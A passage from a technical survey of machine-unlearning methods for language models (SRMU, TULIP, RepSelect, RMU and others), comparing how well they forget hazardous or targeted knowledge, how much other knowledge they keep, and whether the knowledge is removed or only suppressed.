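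Tang and Khanna prove that one step on a single triple lowers the similarity between the forgotten and the retained text. With many retained texts, this holds only if their arrangement meets a condition, which it did in 94 percent of the updates measured. The proof also assumes that only one text's average moves, although a real update moves all of them. A more convincing result is that training with the contrastive loss alone, before any forgetting, made an unmodified unlearning method work better. This suggests that the separation itself helps.

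Whether it helps to move activations apart or together may depend on which loss does the forgetting. CLReg, which moves them apart, relies on another method for forgetting, often a form of ascent, whose updates spread to any text with similar activations. RA² uses no ascent, so making forgotten text resemble retained text doesn't create that risk. The methods also act at different depths, and CLReg uses averages over whole texts while RA² works on single tokens. Still, the reversed version of RA² shows that a model can keep its MMLU score while losing the ability to answer harmless questions in a hazardous context, so evaluations of methods that separate activations should test for this loss.

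### SRMU: moving some features more than others

The methods so far treat an activation as a whole. SRMU, from *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, keeps the form of RMU's loss but gives each entry of the activation its own target. It averages the activations over the forget set to get a vector *v*_f, and over the retain set to get *v*_r. It then combines the two vectors into an importance map with one number per entry, scaled so that the largest is 1.

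The paper tries three formulas for the map. Suppose an activation has three entries, with averages of (4, 2, 0.5) on the forget set and (1, 2, 2) on the retain set. The formulas then give:

| Formula for each entry, before scaling | Entry mainly active on forget set | Entry equally active on both | Entry mainly active on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio: log(1 + *v*_f / *v*_r) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
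| Difference: max(0, *v*_f − *v*_r) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Product: *v*_f × *v*_r | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The target for a forget-set activation is

$$c\,(V \odot I),$$

where *I* is the importance map, *V* is a list of random signs (each +1 or −1), and the symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With *c* = 10, the signs (+, −, +) and the ratio formula, the target is (10, −4.3, 1.4). As in RMU, training minimizes the squared distance to this target and adds a retain term.

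SRMU has the same kind of fixed endpoint as RMU. Its importance map is also meant to reduce overlap by concentrating the change on entries that retained text uses little. The loss only partly does this, because an entry with an importance of zero gets a target of zero rather than its original value. With the difference formula, training would move the second entry in the example from 2 to 0, although both kinds of text use it equally. Using the original values as targets for such entries would protect them better.

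The product formula is even stranger, because the paper describes it as a way to find shared features that need caution, but the target moves the entries for those features the most. The random signs have no more meaning than RMU's random vector, although they make the directions from different runs much less similar to each other than RMU's all-positive vectors are.

In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou select whole attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. To choose them, they freeze the model and learn scaling factors, one for each entry of each head's output, that make the forget set easier to predict. A penalty keeps most factors near zero, and the heads with the largest factors count as the most relevant. The selection doesn't restrict which weights change. They train the model with RMU's loss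 while adding small disturbances to the selected heads, aimed at restoring the model's original predictions. The selection therefore serves mainly to defend against later recovery of the knowledge.

### Editing features from a sparse autoencoder

An importance map works on the raw entries of an activation, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder offers other units to edit. It is a small extra network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands:

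$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0,$$

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ is its strength on the current token. A developer looks for features that are active on the forget set and mostly silent on the retain set.

One option is to edit the activation while the model runs. If a hazardous feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 2, subtracting it turns an activation of (3, 1) into (1.8, −0.6). No weights change, so this avoids the runaway updates of gradient ascent, and text that doesn't activate the feature is processed as before. The model will still do worse on legitimate virology text that activates the same feature. The knowledge also stays in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the subtraction.

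The other option is to train the weights until the feature no longer activates on the forget set, which makes the edit part of the model itself. This training also has an endpoint, because a feature's activation can't go below zero. But it changes weights that the model also uses for other text, so the overlap problem returns and the developer again needs a retain term.

### TULIP: a different layer for each input

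RMU and LUNAR use one layer for the whole forget set. Kim and colleagues argue that no single layer suits every input, because a model's next-word prediction settles at different depths for different texts. To test this, they compared a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on all the TOFU authors with one retrained without 5 percent of them.

They gave both models the same question and the same opening words of the answer. At one layer, they replaced the retrained model's activation for the last token with the other model's activation, then ran the retrained model's remaining layers. The retrained model predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens correctly on its own, since many words in an answer are easy to guess from those before them, and all of them with the other model's activation.

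Some success was expected, because the last layer's activation already contains a nearly finished prediction. The more informative results are how early the transplant could work and how much this varied. For each token, Kim and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the transplant worked and kept working at every later layer. They call this the formation–readout boundary. Up to the boundary, the model forms the answer from its stored knowledge. The remaining layers only turn the result into a prediction, which even a model without that knowledge can do. The boundary varied widely between tokens.

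A developer normally has no retrained model, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens. This technique feeds an intermediate activation directly into the model's final normalization and output layer to see which token the model would predict from it. If "historical" is the top prediction at layer 14, loses the lead at layer 15, then regains it at layer 18 and keeps it through the final layer, the estimated boundary is layer 18.

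At that layer, the forget loss is the squared cosine between the normalized activation φ(*h*) and *w*, the row of the output layer that produces the target token's logit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TULIP}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\cos\big(\varphi(h),\, w\big)^2\right].$$

The logit is the inner product of these two vectors, so the loss reaches its minimum when the logit is zero. If the lens originally gave "historical", "romance" and "crime" logits of 4, 2 and 1, reducing the first to zero and leaving the others unchanged would lower the probability of "historical" from 84 to 9 percent. Gradient ascent would keep pushing the logit down indefinitely, whereas TULIP would push it back up if it went below zero.

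TULIP therefore replaces ascent with a loss that has an endpoint. It also reduces one kind of overlap, because the gradient from each forget token reaches only the layers up to that token's boundary. This protects the later layers, which every text needs for turning activations into words. The protection is incomplete because a layer that forms the answer for one input may be part of the readout for another, so TULIP adds a retain term at every layer.

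In single runs, Kim and colleagues found that forget quality was highest when they applied the loss exactly at the estimated boundary. It was lower when they applied the loss a few layers earlier or later, and no fixed layer did as well. If the edit is too early, the layers after it may still be able to rebuild the answer. If it is too late, it may disrupt general-purpose computation.

They also used the same layer choice with other methods' losses. With gradient difference, average word overlap on questions the model should still answer rose from 0.80 to 0.94, about the same as for the retrained model. The forget loss was still gradient ascent, so much of the harm in ordinary gradient difference seems to have come from changing the later layers. Forget quality remained very poor, at 0.0001.

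### RepSelect: filtering an ascent update

RepSelect also keeps gradient ascent, but it removes the most widely shared parts of the update before applying the rest. So an activation-level method can still use ascent, and an output-level method can avoid it. A developer has to decide separately which loss to use and which parts of the model's internals to protect.

Sondej and colleagues compared the gradient for unlearning a fact with the gradients for other facts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradient for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France had a cosine of about 0.84 with the gradient for another fact about a capital, but only 0.07 to 0.10 with gradients for facts such as what water contains. Most of the update applied to sentences about capitals in general rather than to Paris. When they looked at individual weights, they found that the unwanted effects ran along whole rows and columns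 of the weight matrix, which correspond to directions in the activations.

Sondej and colleagues first train a small adapter on the forget set for one pass, using ordinary gradient descent, so that the model reproduces the unwanted content more readily. Without this step, the gradients might mostly reflect harmless activations. The step made little difference for hazardous biology and cybersecurity, which the models already answered questions about. For two unwanted behaviours, one of them sycophancy, and for facts about famous people, omitting it reduced the unlearning gain by 14 to 66 percent.

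With the adapter switched on, RepSelect runs through the forget set once and adds up the gradients of the ascent loss for each feedforward matrix. No weights change yet. For one matrix, the sum is

$$G = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top},$$

where *a*ₜ is the activation that enters the matrix at token *t* and *g*ₜ is the gradient at its output. The method then discards the adapter.

The next step is a singular value decomposition, which splits *G* into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength, called its singular value. Patterns that recur across many tokens have large singular values. RepSelect takes the 512 strongest pairs and weakens them. On the input side, it multiplies the part of the update along direction *i* by

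$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i},$$

where λᵢ is that direction's singular value and λ_min is the smallest of the 512. It does the same on the output side. The weakest of the chosen directions stays as it was, and so does everything outside the 512.

A small example shows how strong this filter is. Suppose an update has four pairs of directions and we weaken the top three:

| Strength in the original update | After filtering one side | After filtering both sides |
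|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (outside the chosen directions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Filtering one side makes the chosen directions equally strong. Filtering both sides reverses their order of strength, so the pattern that dominated the gradient-ascent update barely affects the result.

Finally, RepSelect subtracts the filtered matrix, multiplied by a step size α, from the original weights:

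$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, G_{\text{filtered}}.$$

This is the only unlearning step. Because the filtered update doesn't depend on the step size α, a developer can save it and try several values of α without training again. Sondej and colleagues allow the largest change that keeps the KL divergence from the original model at or below 0.01 on ordinary Wikipedia text.

They justify the filter by arguing that the strongest directions represent general content and the weaker ones specific facts. In models unlearning hazardous biology, the strong directions corresponded to words like "virus", "RNA" and "the". A weak one responded to sentences about a particular technique for engineering one strain of rotavirus.

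Their variance measurements fit this account less neatly. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten directions of the forget-set activations accounted for 19.3 percent of the variance on the forget set and 4.5 percent on the retain set, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the ratio was only 1.4. The strong directions are therefore more typical of the forget set, relative to ordinary text, than the weak ones. The argument for weakening the strong directions is that they also carry the most retain-set variance per direction, so changing them disturbs more of what the model should keep.

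The ablations are better evidence that the filter works. Without it, ascent reached the KL divergence limit before achieving meaningful unlearning. When Sondej and colleagues confined the update to a single band of directions, lower-variance bands generally removed more of the unwanted content. An exception was harmful answers about animals in Qwen3.5-9B, where higher-variance bands removed more at first.

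They now recommend a version that takes the directions from retain-set gradients and divides each by the square of its singular value. This follows more directly from the goal of forgetting as much as possible for a given change in behaviour on the retain set. To a good approximation, the update that does this divides each direction by its variance on that set, which the squared singular values estimate. This version also doesn't assume that whatever is strong in the forget set must be general.

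The filter addresses overlap but does not make ascent converge. RepSelect avoids runaway ascent by taking a single step. This resembles the theorem by Melamed and colleagues, in which one ascent step of the right size is enough. When Sondej and colleagues repeated the filtered ascent over several passes, training became unstable. Replacing the ascent loss with NPO restored stability, but the results were no better than with one step.

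## How much non-target knowledge survives

RMU and its successors usually preserve far more of a model's performance on tests of broad ability than gradient ascent does. They preserve near-target knowledge, such as ordinary virology, much less well, and some fail on harmless questions that appear next to words from the forget set. An MMLU average mostly reflects broad ability, so it can stay level even when these other losses are severe.

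A method that barely unlearns will keep nearly all non-target knowledge, so retention scores are only comparable between models that have forgotten similar amounts of the target knowledge. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on a four-choice test, so a fall from 52 to 26 percent is a loss of nearly all the knowledge the test can detect, rather than half.

### Broad ability

Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 and compared it with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, from Yao and colleagues, combines gradient ascent with training on random answers and a KL retain term. SCRUB pushes the model's output probabilities away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SSD shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

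| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.1% | 7.33 | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| RMU | 57.1% | 7.10 | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| SCRUB | 51.2% | 1.43 | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| LLMU | 44.7% | 1.00 | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| SSD | 40.7% | 5.48 | 50.2% | 35.0% |

The RMU model forgot the most target knowledge of the four and lost the least non-target knowledge, so unequal forgetting can't explain its lead. Its accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which were not an unlearning target, stayed at 45.8 percent, while SSD lowered accuracy to 33.8 percent. The SCRUB model is another that got a passable exam score but could hardly hold a conversation.

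But these baselines were weak. SCRUB and SSD came from image classification, and Li and colleagues note that SCRUB is known to do badly when the forget set lacks much of the relevant training data, which may have been the case here. They did not test NPO, which appeared the same year, and they ran the baselines only on Zephyr. On the larger models Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.0 and 1.1 points, respectively, and accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell to 30.7 and 34.0 percent.

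Later comparisons match the methods more closely on how much they forget. Ling and colleagues tuned several methods until Zephyr scored between 25 and 31 percent on WMDP, and averaged ten runs of each. MMLU accuracy was 27.0 percent after plain gradient ascent, 50.8 after gradient difference and 56.5 after RMU. But gradient difference scored 0.0 on TruthfulQA, where an automatic judge checks written answers against reference answers, compared with 34.5 for RMU and 34.8 for the original model.

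*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a larger gap. In its tests of unlearning hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B, every method lowered accuracy on that material to between 25 and 27 percent. MMLU accuracy fell from 57.4 percent to 55.2 with RMU, 28.4 with NPO plus a KL retain term, and 26.9 with gradient ascent plus the same term.

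That is a large difference at equal forgetting, but the comparison favours RMU. Pan and Wang trained the ascent and NPO models themselves but downloaded RMU models that other researchers had already tuned and released. They also describe WMDP's multiple-choice questions as the forget set. If they applied ascent directly to those questions, they trained the model to avoid correct answer letters, and MMLU answers have the same form. RMU, as Li and colleagues designed it, trains on research papers and code documents instead.

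RMU's good average doesn't hold for every model either. On the newer Qwen3-8B, Ling and colleagues found that RMU lowered MMLU accuracy from 72.9 to 57.3 percent, a loss of about a third of the model's original margin above chance. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions was still 36.3 percent. Their method, RA², which moves forget-set activations toward nearby activations from ordinary text, lowered hazardous biology accuracy further, to 31.0 percent, and kept MMLU accuracy at 66.6 percent.

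### The subjects next to the target

Li and colleagues also published separate scores for the MMLU subjects nearest to biology and cybersecurity. Each cell shows accuracy before and after RMU:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
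| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores in college biology and computer science changed little. Each subject has only about a hundred questions, so shifts of a few points may be noise. Virology scores fell to chance in two of the three models. In Zephyr, RMU removed 97 percent of the above-chance score in ordinary virology but only 84 percent in hazardous biology, which was the target. Computer security lost half of its above-chance score.

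Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security barely show in its average MMLU score. If all 57 subjects count equally, these losses lower the score by 0.8 points, and the total drop was only 1.0 points.

SCRUB kept more than RMU in virology (40.3 percent) and computer security (62.0 percent), but it also left much more of the hazardous knowledge in place. None of the baselines came near RMU's level of forgetting, so we can't tell from these results which method would spare virology best at that level.

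Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the retain set, because Wikitext gives RMU no information about where the hazardous part of a subject ends. They suggest working around the loss by serving the unlearned model to the public and giving vetted virologists and security professionals access to the original. This only works for models that stay on a company's servers, and it doesn't help a student with an ordinary question about viruses.

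The damage to neighbouring subjects isn't peculiar to biology. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove whole school subjects from Zephyr, with textbooks as the forget set, and measured a closely related subject that should have stayed:

| Subject to forget | Accuracy on it | Related subject to keep | Accuracy on it | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
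| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | College and high school mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |

Part of each drop in the overall score is intended, because MMLU includes the forgotten subjects. The above-chance score in jurisprudence fell by about three quarters. This is unsurprising when the forget set consists of law textbooks, and it is hard to say which jurisprudence questions a model without any knowledge of law should still get right. The above-chance score in econometrics, which is mostly statistics, fell by about a fifth. In mathematics, Zephyr lost more than half of its above-chance score, which fell by 5.4 points from only 9.6.

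### Invented authors at equal forgetting

TOFU gives a finer comparison between RMU and the output-level methods. The authors that a model should remember are invented people like those it should forget, and the questions about them have the same form, so they are close to the target in everything except the facts. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* also included RMU in its comparison of NPO, TNPO and WGA on Llama-2-7B, with 10 percent of the authors to forget and a KL retain term for every method. The table adds RMU to the earlier scores for extraction strength, or how much of the original answers a model still holds:

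| Method | Authors to forget | Authors to keep | Authors to keep, rephrased | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| TNPO | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| WGA | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

RMU beats NPO here in both forgetting and retention. But RMU, TNPO and WGA forgot almost equally, and WGA retained two and a half times as much as RMU about the other authors. WGA is still a form of gradient ascent, one that reduces each token's weight as the model forgets that token. This result is therefore good evidence that an activation-level loss need not preserve more than an output-level one. Neither WGA nor RMU keeps updating the model at full strength after it has forgotten.

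Model utility hides the difference, as an MMLU average does. RMU's utility fell only from 0.63 to 0.59, while its extraction strength on the authors to keep fell from 0.83 to 0.26. Utility also covers real authors and world facts, and it gives credit for answers that are roughly right. Extraction strength depends on exact wording, which a model could lose while still knowing an author's genre, so the loss of knowledge is probably smaller than the drop in extraction strength implies. However, RMU's score on rephrased answers also fell, from 0.53 to 0.20.

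An important caveat is that the RMU in this table is not quite the method that did so well on WMDP. The comparison replaced RMU's usual retain term, which holds activations in place, with a KL term on the output. The earlier argument that RMU can't drift far on the retain set depends on the original term. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* had tried that activation-level term with NPO, found its effect unstable, and chose KL for all methods.

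### How much depends on RMU's settings

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* used the G-effect to measure how much RMU depends on the chosen layer and on *c*, the length of the random target vector. It applied RMU's forget loss at layers 11, 22 and 33 of Llama-2-7B with *c* = 5, and layer 22 looked better than the other two. The value of *c* also mattered, and a bad one could work against unlearning. The final comparison used layer 21 with *c* = 2 for Llama-2-7B, and layer 9 with *c* = 4 for the smaller Phi-1.5.

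Dang and colleagues found that RMU with its usual *c* worked on Zephyr only in the early layers, so a developer relying on that result would have searched the wrong layers in this case. The two cases differ in model, forget set and retain term, so it's impossible to tell which of these changed which layer worked best. In practice, settings don't transfer, and each new model needs its own search.

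The same measurements showed that RMU's forgetting did similar damage to other knowledge, which the researchers compared to the effect of plain gradient ascent. They measured the forget loss without a retain term, so the result describes the damage that the retain term has to counteract, not the performance of the full method. It does show that a fixed target doesn't make the forget loss selective.

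When Phi-1.5 was trained to forget 10 percent of the authors, the tuned RMU reduced extraction strength for the remaining authors from 0.44 to 0.03 and utility from 0.52 to 0.32. NPO reduced them to 0.09 and 0.39, though it also forgot somewhat less. WGA kept extraction strength at 0.35 and utility at 0.52 while forgetting everything the score could detect. Phi-1.5 is small, so it may have less room to move some activations without moving others.

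### Harmless questions in hazardous company

The damage can also appear in questions unrelated to the target. Ling and colleagues added text related to the forget set to ordinary MMLU questions without changing the correct answers. One test inserts forget-set content into the question, another places a complete WMDP question before it, and a third adds a short cue that sounds related to biological hazards. A model that had lost only hazardous knowledge should do about as well as before on all three tests.

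In the table, RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training on the activations, which makes the unlearning harder to undo. The original model's accuracy differs between tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | Plain MMLU | Forget-set content inserted | After a WMDP question | After a hazardous cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
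| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 64.1 |
| Gradient difference | 29.1 | 53.1 | 49.2 | 34.3 | 42.7 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 53.1 |

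The unlearned Zephyr models all score within three points of one another on hazardous biology, so these rows are a fairly clean comparison. RMU and RA² are indistinguishable on plain MMLU. After a single WMDP question, RMU is close to guessing, while RA² keeps a little over half of the original above-chance score. RMU-LAT has the best score on plain MMLU but the worst after a WMDP question. RMU is hardly better than gradient difference on that second test.

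The results are less dramatic on Qwen, where RMU keeps more non-target knowledge after a WMDP question than it does on Zephyr, perhaps partly because it forgot less of the target knowledge. RA² still scores highest in every test while forgetting more than RMU, but it only reduces the problem, since its own score drops by 22 points after a WMDP question.

The cue test also shows why any measure of stability must be reported with accuracy. Ling and colleagues measured how much further the scores for the four answer letters drifted from the original model's after a hazardous cue than after a harmless one. For Zephyr, the extra drift was 1.44 with RMU and 0.60 with RA². It was only 0.07 with plain gradient ascent, because that model was so badly damaged that the cue made little difference.

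Multiple-choice accuracy exaggerates some of these gaps. Ling and colleagues also had models write out answers to 500 questions per test and measured word overlap with the correct answers. After a WMDP question, the original model scored 27.9, RA² 21.0 and RMU 18.1. The ranking is the same as before, but RMU looks much less damaged than its near-chance accuracy suggests. With forget-set content inserted, RMU scored 15.3 and the original 15.0, so this measure shows no loss. Gradient difference scored zero on both tests.

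Ling and colleagues used two existing models as references for how a model without the hazardous knowledge should behave. The developers of one had filtered dual-use biology text out of its training data, which makes it a good reference because it is the closest thing WMDP has to a retrained model. When they plotted the answer probabilities for 3,000 MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question, the results for RA² were closest to those of the two reference models. The plot is weak evidence, though, because it uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving the distances between groups.

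### Five questions earlier in the conversation

Pan and Wang found the same weakness in longer conversations. Before each MMLU question, the model answered five others, and a simulated user told it whether each answer was right and corrected it if not. The five questions came either from WMDP or from MMLU's sociology section. The table gives MMLU accuracy on the final question:

| Model and method | No earlier questions | After five on hazardous biology | After five on sociology |
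|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 57.4% | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 26.9% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| NPO with KL | 28.4% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| RMU | 55.2% | 23.0% | 60.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 55.2% | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 23.9% | 30.7% | 31.8% |
| NPO with KL | 23.6% | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 54.3% | 25.3% | 55.4% |

An RMU model that seems undamaged on single questions drops to chance accuracy once the conversation contains forget-set material. It then scores below models trained with NPO and gradient ascent, even though those did poorly from the start. The RMU model still does well after sociology questions, so the length of the conversation isn't the cause.

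Llama scored 22.95 percent on MMLU after hazardous questions, whether those questions were about biology or cybersecurity and whether or not they offered answer options. The model most likely chose the same letter for every MMLU question, because four different conversations should not otherwise give the same score to two decimal places. This resembles the constant output of a collapsed model, except that it appears only in certain contexts.

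Text on the target topic could plausibly worsen a model's answers to unrelated questions later in the same context. Through attention, the model draws on earlier tokens when it reads a new question, and RMU has trained it to produce a useless vector for tokens on the target topic. Ordinary evaluation never triggers this effect because it presents each MMLU question alone.

This behaviour is defensible when the user is a determined attacker. Someone who has just asked five questions about dangerous pathogens may be the person the unlearning is supposed to stop, and it hardly matters if the model then can't help them with sociology. The behaviour is harder to defend when the user is a medical student, or when a preface about a biosecurity review leaves an RMU model unable to answer a question about chlorophyll. Gibberish is also worse than a refusal, since the user can't tell what went wrong.

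### Why the comparisons disagree

RMU preserves far more non-target knowledge than NPO in Pan and Wang's single-question test, slightly more on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, and less on TOFU with Phi-1.5. Some of this variation must come from tuning. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, Ling and colleagues report a score of 44.6 for knowledge of the retain set with NPO plus a KL retain term, down from 66.9, and 53.2 with RMU. Fan and colleagues reported 24 for NPO on the same task. The gap between the two NPO results is more than twice RMU's lead over NPO in Ling and colleagues' comparison.

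That comparison is still useful because forgetting was nearly equal. On questions about the novels, NPO scored 25.0, RMU 26.9 and RA² 26.6, all slightly below the retrained model's 29.2. On the retain set, RA² scored 55.4 and RMU-LAT 56.8. RA²'s advantage over the RMU family therefore disappears on this task, which doesn't put harmless questions next to forget-set text. MASC, the output-level method with its own stopping rule, scored 65 on the retain set in a separate set of runs, but those runs can't be matched for forgetting.

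Ling and colleagues' tests may also have a tuning problem. JensUn, an output-level method based on a bounded divergence, scored 24.0 percent on plain MMLU with Zephyr. A bounded loss shouldn't diverge as gradient ascent does, so a score at chance suggests poor settings for this task more than a flaw in the loss. When they lowered the weight on RA²'s retain term from 260 to 80, plain MMLU accuracy fell only from 56.6 to 55.3 percent, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43.0 to 29.3 percent, almost exactly RMU's score. Part of RA²'s lead could therefore come from a well-chosen retain weight. A fair test would try several weights for RMU too, and judge each by the harder questions rather than plain MMLU.

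Overlap between the forget and retain data probably explains more of the disagreement. On WMDP, RMU has to separate research papers and code from Wikipedia articles, which look different from the first few words. On TOFU, it has to separate two sets of invented authors in questions with the same wording and style. The second task should be much harder for a loss that moves whole activations, because most of each activation reflects what the questions have in common. WGA acts on the probabilities of particular answer tokens and stops early at each one, so it may disturb the shared part less. The results for law and economics fit this account, since RMU did far more damage to the neighbour that resembled its forget set. But no experiment here varied the overlap while keeping the method, model and settings fixed.

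The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two methods. On Phi-1.5 with 5 percent of the authors to forget, the same RMU model kept more non-target knowledge than the NPO model by extraction strength (0.22 against 0.09) but less by model utility (0.27 against 0.38). RMU had also forgotten more, so we can't tell which method was better from either metric alone.

Even a careful comparison at one level of forgetting is incomplete, because the amount of harmless knowledge lost with each further point of forgetting varies. When Ling and colleagues stopped updating RA²'s anchors during training, accuracy on harmless questions asked after a WMDP question rose from 43.0 to 49.5 percent, but accuracy on hazardous biology questions also rose, from 29.3 to 41.2 percent. Whether the original version is better depends on how many more wrong answers to harmless questions a developer would accept for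 those last 12 points of forgetting.

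## Whether the target knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Changing a model very little is the easiest way to preserve its other knowledge, but a small change may stop the unwanted answers while leaving the underlying information in the weights. Good retention and a low forget score are therefore reassuring only if the forgetting lasts.

### What a low forget score leaves open

Removal means the weights no longer hold the information, so it can't be recovered without supplying it again. Suppression means the weights still hold the information but the model no longer expresses it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between the two, where the knowledge in the activations is weaker but partly recoverable. It classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

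Forget questions test only the model's output, which can be the same whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Suppose a model is asked for Carmen Montenegro's genre and gives "historical", "romance" and "crime" logits of 4, 2 and 1. If unlearning subtracts 6 from the "historical" logit just before the softmax, the probability of "historical" falls from 84 to 1.3 percent. A model that had never learned the genre could also give "historical" 1.3 percent, but reversing the subtraction would restore the first model's answer.

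Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished removal from suppression by training unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others that can't be guessed from those. If the other facts were gone, this training could not bring them back. For knowledge from the original training, it restored 88 percent of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy. Their results also suggest that forgetting looks more durable when researchers first insert the knowledge by fine-tuning, as TOFU does.

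Moving activations doesn't guarantee removal either. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress the output while the activations keep the knowledge. To measure this, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy activations from the unlearned model into the original one, layer by layer. If the original model can still read the answer from them, the knowledge is still there. Let *d*_unl be the drop in the answer's log-probability at one layer, and *d*_ret the drop when the activations come from a retrained model instead. The score is

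$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{\text{layers}} d_{\text{ret}}\cdot \min\!\big(1,\max(0,\,d_{\text{unl}}/d_{\text{ret}})\big)}{\sum_{\text{layers}} d_{\text{ret}}},$$

where the sums cover only layers with a *d*_ret above 0.05. If *d*_ret is 2 at one layer and 1 at another, and *d*_unl is 0.5 and 1, the depth is 0.5. A depth of 1 means that the knowledge is as absent as in the retrained model.

In tests on TOFU, this score rated a model trained on the forget set as retaining more of that knowledge than a model that hadn't been trained on it 97 percent of the time. Word overlap with the correct answers did so 72 percent of the time. However, the score counts knowledge as erased if the activations are too scrambled for the original model to decode, even if further training could make them readable again.

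### Fourteen methods that stop above the retrained model

Yin and colleagues looked for signs of suppression in the output probabilities themselves. For a correct token *y*, they define the margin as

$$m = \log p_y - \log \max_{v \neq y} p_v,$$

the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest rival. It equals the difference between the two logits, so it is 2 for logits of 4, 2 and 1. A negative margin means that the model prefers a wrong token. They measured it at the position in each answer where the model was least certain, because most other words in an answer are easy to predict without knowing the facts.

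They then unlearned 10 percent of the TOFU authors from Llama 3 models of three sizes, using 14 methods. These were gradient difference, RMU, SimNPO, NPO, seven variants of NPO and three others. The table shows the average margin for some of them:

| Model size | Retrained model | RMU | NPO | SimNPO | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −4.01 | −1.22 | −2.03 | −0.59 | −2.33 |
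| 3 billion | −4.17 | −1.66 | −1.64 | −0.33 | −1.55 |
| 8 billion | −4.93 | −3.62 | −2.36 | 0.50 | −5.42 |

In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model's margin stayed above the retrained model's. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which could hardly answer questions about real authors and world facts afterwards. At a margin of −4.01, the correct token is about 1/55 as likely as the most likely alternative. At −1.22, it is about 3/10 as likely, so a small change could make it the most likely token again.

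The pattern is much weaker on the BBC articles in MUSE, where 11 of 13 methods ended within about 1.1 of the retrained model's margin. The TOFU result may therefore not generalize to long text.

### Why training stops there

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by analyzing stationary points of training, where the gradients of the forget and retain terms cancel. NPO's gradient shrinks as the correct token becomes unlikely. The retain term continues to counteract it because 44 percent of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. The two gradients can therefore cancel while the correct token still has some probability, and training for longer won't change a model that has reached that point.

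Their theorem uses a simple inequality. If the correct token has probability *p*, its strongest rival can have at most 1 − *p*, so

$$m \;\ge\; \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

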